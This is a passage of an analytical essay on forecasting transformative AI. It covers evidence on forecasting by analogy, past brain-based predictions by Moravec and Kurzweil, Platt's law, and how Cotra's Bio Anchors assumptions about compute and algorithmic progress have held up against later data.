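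An account that introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent replied that putting AI in the same class as past technologies needs as much justification as taking it out. Another commenter made a point that matches the earlier distinction between L and c. This commenter thought history was a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but a poor one to whether it can automate all intellectual work, since electricity and telephones had no obvious way of doing that.

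Narayanan and Kapoor's view is also hard to test, because forecasters can't easily show that "decades" is wrong until decades have passed. They say the world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only within their opponents' worldview.

A claimed difference is testable only if someone says in advance which part of the lag it shortens, by how much, and what result would count against it. If AI does the work of adoption, for example, each new generation of systems should need fewer weeks of human engineering before a typical customer can use it routinely. If the number of weeks stays the same for five years while AI systems improve greatly, f is probably small. If self-improvement shortens the lag, companies outside the AI industry should reorganise faster soon after AI research speeds up.

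The share of American work hours that involve AI would make a good general test. Suppose it was 2% in August 2024. If the share doubles every year, it reaches 8% in August 2026 and half of all hours in 2029. If it doubles every five years, it is about 2.6% in August 2026 and doesn't reach half until 2047. A repeat of the 2024 survey could distinguish these forecasts long before the share reaches half, but it would have to be more precise than the original, whose highest estimate was seven times its lowest.

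## How forecasts by analogy have turned out

Nobody will know for years who was right about how fast AI spreads, but two researchers have measured how well people forecast by analogy on questions that get answered sooner.

### An experiment with eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts had ended, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. An earlier draft (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes the procedure in more detail.

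Each expert read an account of a conflict, up to two pages long and disguised where necessary, and saw three to six possible outcomes. One group picked the outcome they thought most likely. The other group listed similar conflicts they knew about, wrote down the main similarities and differences, and rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10. They also matched each past conflict's ending to the closest of the possible outcomes. The researchers then followed a fixed rule and used the outcome matched to the expert's highest-rated conflict as the forecast.

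| Forecasts | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 28% |
| Unaided judgment | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert knew one | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert knew two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Structured analogies did better than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where unaided experts were right 73% of the time and structured analogies 57%. Both methods did worse than chance on the takeover bid.

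Knowing several analogies helped much more than general expertise. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less, and discussing the problem with colleagues made no real difference. Experts who could think of only one analogy scored barely higher than the 34% scored by those who tried to think of one and failed.

A forecaster with one analogy can't tell which of its features are accidental. Green and Armstrong give the example of American officials who approved an oil refinery in Maine because of the record of Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

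The experts also gave their own predictions after rating their analogies. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction differed from the one the analogies implied. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the fixed rule would have been right 45% of the time. Some of these experts may have felt that the new conflict was too different from the old ones. If so, the feeling wasn't a good guide, though 22 cases are too few to be sure.

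The researchers also didn't assign experts to methods at random, and people who could recall two similar conflicts may already have understood that kind of conflict better. The method changed several things at once, so the results don't show whether writing down the differences helped.

### Forecasting something that has never happened

Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows why past cases are useful. Kahneman was on a team developing a new school curriculum, and the members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months to prepare a proposal. He then asked a member with a lot of curriculum experience to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40% of such teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

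Those earlier projects must have differed from Kahneman's in subject, staff and budget, but they were all attempts to do the same kind of thing, and their outcomes were known. Nobody can make such a list for transformative AI. The brain, evolution and electricity help with three separate questions: how much computation intelligence uses, how much is needed to find it, and how long an economy takes to adapt. None of them is an earlier case of transformative AI, so a forecaster can't treat them as three analogies of the kind that raised accuracy to 56%.

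We know of only one case in which human-level intelligence was produced, so someone forecasting the compute it requires is closer to the position of the experts who scored 38%. Even that comparison is generous, because those experts only had to choose from a short list, whereas Cotra had to place a number in a range of nearly twenty orders of magnitude. The experiment is good evidence that people should look for several past cases and decide in advance how to use them, but it is little help in judging how accurate a forecast from evolution will be.

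### What Moravec and Kurzweil predicted

The brain has supplied AI forecasts for decades, so there is some history to go on. Commentators disagree about what the earliest forecasts were, however. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Hans Moravec predicts strong AI in about 2010. Karnofsky gives the prediction as 2010 to 2020. Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) gives separate dates for the hardware and for the machines that would use it:

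- **Supercomputers:** He estimated that a humanlike computer needs ten trillion operations per second, or 10^13, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this before 2010.
- **Personal computers:** He expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by 2030, under the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years".
- **Intelligent machines:** He expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, which means by about 2038.

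Moravec's 2010 date was for expensive hardware. Some readers take "human equivalence" to mean intelligent machines by 2028, while others think he meant only the computing power. One of the latter read him as saying that the research could begin properly only once hardware was cheap. In 1999 Moravec gave 2040 as his date for human-level AI. That is thirty years later than his first date if he meant 2010, but only a small revision if he meant 2028 or 2038.

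Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, also began by predicting when hardware would match the brain. In 2001 he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. He expected human-level AI in the late 2020s.

A graphics card that cost around $1,000 in 2023 could do a few times 10^13 ordinary operations per second. It passed Moravec's 2030 target years early but fell short of Kurzweil's by a factor of several hundred. The two had used the same analogy, but their estimates of how much computation the brain does differed by a factor of 2,000. Moravec thought a thousandfold error in such an estimate would shift the arrival of intelligent machines by about 20 years.

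### Opposite verdicts on Moravec

Yudkowsky treats Moravec's forecast as the first in a series of failures. He agrees that Moravec nearly got the supercomputer date right, and gives the actual year as 2008, but thinks this didn't help predict AI. Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and human-level AI didn't follow.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky calls the same forecast impressive. He thinks it should be compared with what most people believed in 1988, that AI was nowhere close and could be ignored. Moravec was forecasting a technology several decades away, when there was no roadmap and nothing like it existed. Karnofsky adds that Yudkowsky seems to expect AGI between 2025 and 2040, and that Moravec's forecast looks even better if Yudkowsky is right.

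Paul Christiano similarly wrote that anyone who says a method has never worked should say which other method did better, and that forecasts resembling biological anchors seemed to have done fairly well. He also found Moravec's view more reasonable than the one Yudkowsky held ten years later. In 1999, as a teenager, Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic date for AI to surpass humans.

Karnofsky's praise for Moravec's forecast depends a lot on which other forecasts it is compared with. If AI arrives in 2060, Karnofsky's median estimate, then Moravec's forecast of 2015 was 45 years too early, which is as far off as a forecast of 2105. Moravec did better only than people who expected AI much later than 2105, or never.

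Both verdicts also rely on a date that Moravec seems to have given for supercomputers. By the dates in his book, it is too early for Yudkowsky to call the AI forecast a failure or for Karnofsky to call it a success. But the simple inference that human-level AI arrives once a supercomputer matches the brain's operations per second did fail. As a point estimate, it was at least 18 years too early as of 2026.

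### Always thirty years away

More generally, Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's forecast came out at thirty years because that sounds reasonable, and that her calculations did not determine it. The writer Charles Platt had observed that AI forecasts put strong AI thirty years away, and Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050.

Matthew Barnett drew Platt's line through a graph of past predictions that AI Impacts had collected, and thought it fitted well enough for a law that was half a joke. Karnofsky disagreed. He thought a line fitted to the same data would lie some way from Platt's, and would have given a wait of more than thirty years for a forecast made in 2020. He also pointed out that people who used Bio Anchors didn't all reach the same estimate. His own median was about 40 years away, and he knew several people with medians of 15 years or less.

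The forecasts that come up in this debate show how loose the pattern is.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2028 to 2038 | 40 to 50 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | By 2023 | Up to 30 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2020 | 21 |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 | 41 |
| Kurzweil | About 2000 | Late 2020s | Just under 30 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | 2060 | 39 |
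| Cotra | 2022 | 2040 | 18 |

Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician, cited Platt's law in the same speech and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. These forecasters weren't all predicting the same event, and the list isn't a fair sample, since people remember some forecasts better than others.

Karnofsky accepts a weaker version of the suspicion, that forecasters have been saying "a few decades" for a few decades. He replies that this was a good answer for most of that time if AI arrives around the middle of this century.

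A median that keeps moving isn't necessarily a mistake either. If AI had a constant 2.3% chance of arriving each year, the correct median would always be 30 years away. But this wouldn't justify a moving median in Cotra's forecast, which depends on compute growing towards a fixed target. If her inputs were right, her median date should stay the same.

That is closer to what has happened since 2020. Under Platt's law, forecasters in 2026 would expect AI in 2056. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the dates now discussed fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and people who expect AI later than that mostly think current methods will fail.

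### Bio Anchors and the growth of compute

Scott Alexander reviewed how the report has held up in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks Cotra was right about most of her premises but that her median was about twenty years too late. For the numbers, he relies on John Crox's 2025 report card on a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, who had added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years.

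The comparison uses effective compute, which is the raw compute a developer can use in training multiplied by the improvement in algorithms.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.8-fold (implied) | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander gives 3.6-fold a year both for the forecast growth in effective compute and for the measured growth in raw compute. The two figures could match by coincidence, since the forecast implies 2.8-fold growth in raw compute if algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year. But 3.6-fold growth doesn't reproduce Cotra's median of 2050. The middle of her compute distribution is very roughly 10^35 FLOP, and at that rate a project starting from 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 would reach it in about 2041. At 2.5-fold a year, it would do so in 2049.

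Crox gives a rate of about 2.5 for Davidson's original model and a measured rate of about 12. Most likely, 3.6 describes the years up to 2025, when Cotra expected spending to rise unusually fast, and 2.5 describes the decades after that. Growth was much faster than she forecast, whichever of those two figures is used.

Alexander is also right to put most of the blame on algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, they account for about three quarters of the gap if the forecast was 3.6, and a little under three fifths if it was 2.5. If only that forecast were corrected, Cotra's calculation would have reached 10^35 FLOP between about 2033 and 2035.

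### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was too low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. In a passage that Alexander quotes, she relies mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation successive image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a network that set a record in 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Her other evidence was an older survey of six fields, which Christiano summarised for her as halving times of 13 to 36 months.

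She then chose a slower rate, a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on an image recognition benchmark, but nobody can yet measure progress on a transformative task, so improvements there have to come indirectly. She also said many readers would want to change this number.

Threefold growth a year means a halving every seven or eight months, which is faster than anything in the evidence she cited. If she had used the 16-month halving time from Hernandez and Brown, algorithms in her model would have improved about 1.7-fold a year. That would have removed less than a third of the error, because most of it was already in her evidence.

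Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was too easy a target. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is fastest on difficult ones, where researchers still have plenty of improvements to find. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also criticised her for using single values for the rates of progress instead of distributions. Alexander thinks distributions might have exposed how much the forecast depended on the rate of algorithmic progress. As it was, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

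The threefold figure measures progress on things AI systems can already do, but Cotra needed to know how fast the requirement for transformative AI is falling, which nobody can measure yet. Alexander doesn't pursue this difference. Cotra's reason for choosing a slower rate could still be right. If so, developers are further from her anchors than the 10.7-fold figure suggests.

### Whether the anchors have passed a test

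This error came entirely from the estimate of a trend in computer science, not from the biological comparisons that critics had objected to. They had said that brains and evolution are too different from AI to show how much compute it will need. The anchors could still be wrong, though Alexander leans toward thinking they were right. He writes that they match how far AI has come and how far it seems to have left to go, but also says that this may have been luck.

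Alexander's best evidence is that Davidson's model, recalculated with Epoch's numbers, gives AGI in about 2030, which he says matches current opinion. But that date doesn't depend only on the growth of compute. Crox also changed another input because he thought existing systems could already automate 1% to 10% of AI research tasks. Current opinion is also a set of forecasts, and if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050, Cotra's original median will have been right and the corrected one wrong.

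To see what would count as a test, suppose effective compute grows at a constant rate from 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. The table shows when developers would reach each of Cotra's anchors, measured in FLOP used with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | At 2.5-fold a year | At 3.6-fold | At 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2031 | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short-horizon | 10^31 | 2039 | 2034 | 2027 |
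| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2045 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium-horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2048 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long-horizon | 10^38 | 2056 | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2064 | 2051 | 2037 |

Growth of 10.7-fold a year can't last until 2037 because chips and budgets are limited, so the later dates in the last column are too early. The column still shows how hard it would be to refute the anchors as a group. If transformative AI arrived in 2027, somebody could credit the short-horizon anchor. If it arrived in 2031 or 2034, they could credit the medium-horizon or long-horizon anchor instead. A set of estimates that covers thirteen orders of magnitude will usually contain something close to the truth, whether or not the biology was useful.

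Developers have probably passed only the lowest anchor so far. If the 10.7-fold figure is right and growth continued, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. This is evidence against the lower part of Cotra's distribution, to which she gave little weight, but it is no evidence about whether 10^34 or 10^41 FLOP would be enough.

Alexander thinks the data also rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't AGI. This confuses Cotra's horizon, which describes what a system needs during training, with METR's task lengths, which describe the work that the finished system can do. If systems that learned mostly by predicting the next word can do work that takes people hours, then short-horizon training can produce longer-horizon abilities, which counts slightly in favour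 of the anchor. Developers also haven't reached the 10^31 FLOP that the anchor calls for.

His claim that the choice of anchor matters less than the growth rate is better supported. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by seven orders of magnitude, which is about 17 years of growth at Cotra's rate but only seven at Epoch's.

Six years of data have tested her assumptions about compute, and one was badly wrong. The data have barely tested the anchors themselves or the upper bound from evolution. To refute that bound, developers would have to use the equivalent of 10^41 FLOP and fail.

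### A child's computation as an upper bound

Developers have passed one biological quantity even in raw compute, the computation that one brain does while growing up, which is about 10^24 FLOP by Cotra's estimate. She didn't use it as an upper bound, but someone might argue, as people do about evolution, that engineers should need no more computation than an unplanned natural process, and we now know how that prediction turned out.

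OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 20 times the child's figure. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. Leading developers now rarely publish training compute figures, and there doesn't seem to be a public one for Claude Mythos Preview. Still, it would be very surprising if a leading 2026 model had used less compute than GPT-4.

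None of these models has transformed the economy, so 10^24 FLOP was not enough with the methods developers had, and the bound was wrong for the AI of the early 2020s. Better methods might one day bring the requirement below that figure.

Part of the explanation could be that Cotra's figure for the brain is too low. Joe Carlsmith's range for the brain's useful computation goes up to 10^17 FLOP per second. At that speed, a childhood comes to 10^26 FLOP, which developers have only recently passed.

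The more interesting explanation is that evolution gives a baby a head start. A network starts with random parameters, so its training has to supply some of what evolution gave the baby, as well as what a child learns. Here the objection that the two systems are very different would have been correct, because this particular difference raises the requirement for AI.

It is harder to say how much this raises the requirement. The human genome can hold only a fraction of the detail that a large model stores. But evolution could have passed on a very good way of learning, which might take up little space and save an enormous amount of computation. Some of the extra compute may also go into learning about far more subjects than any one person knows.

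Developers could test the explanation with a network they have already trained. A person takes perhaps three years, or 10^8 seconds, to learn a new profession, which is about 10^23 FLOP at Cotra's speed for the brain. If a trained model could learn a whole profession with no more computation than that, its original training would look like a substitute for evolution, and the missing starting point would explain most of the failure. If models kept needing far more, the cause would more likely be how they learn. Developers already teach trained models narrow skills with much less than 10^23 FLOP, mainly where examples are plentiful or a computer can check the answers.
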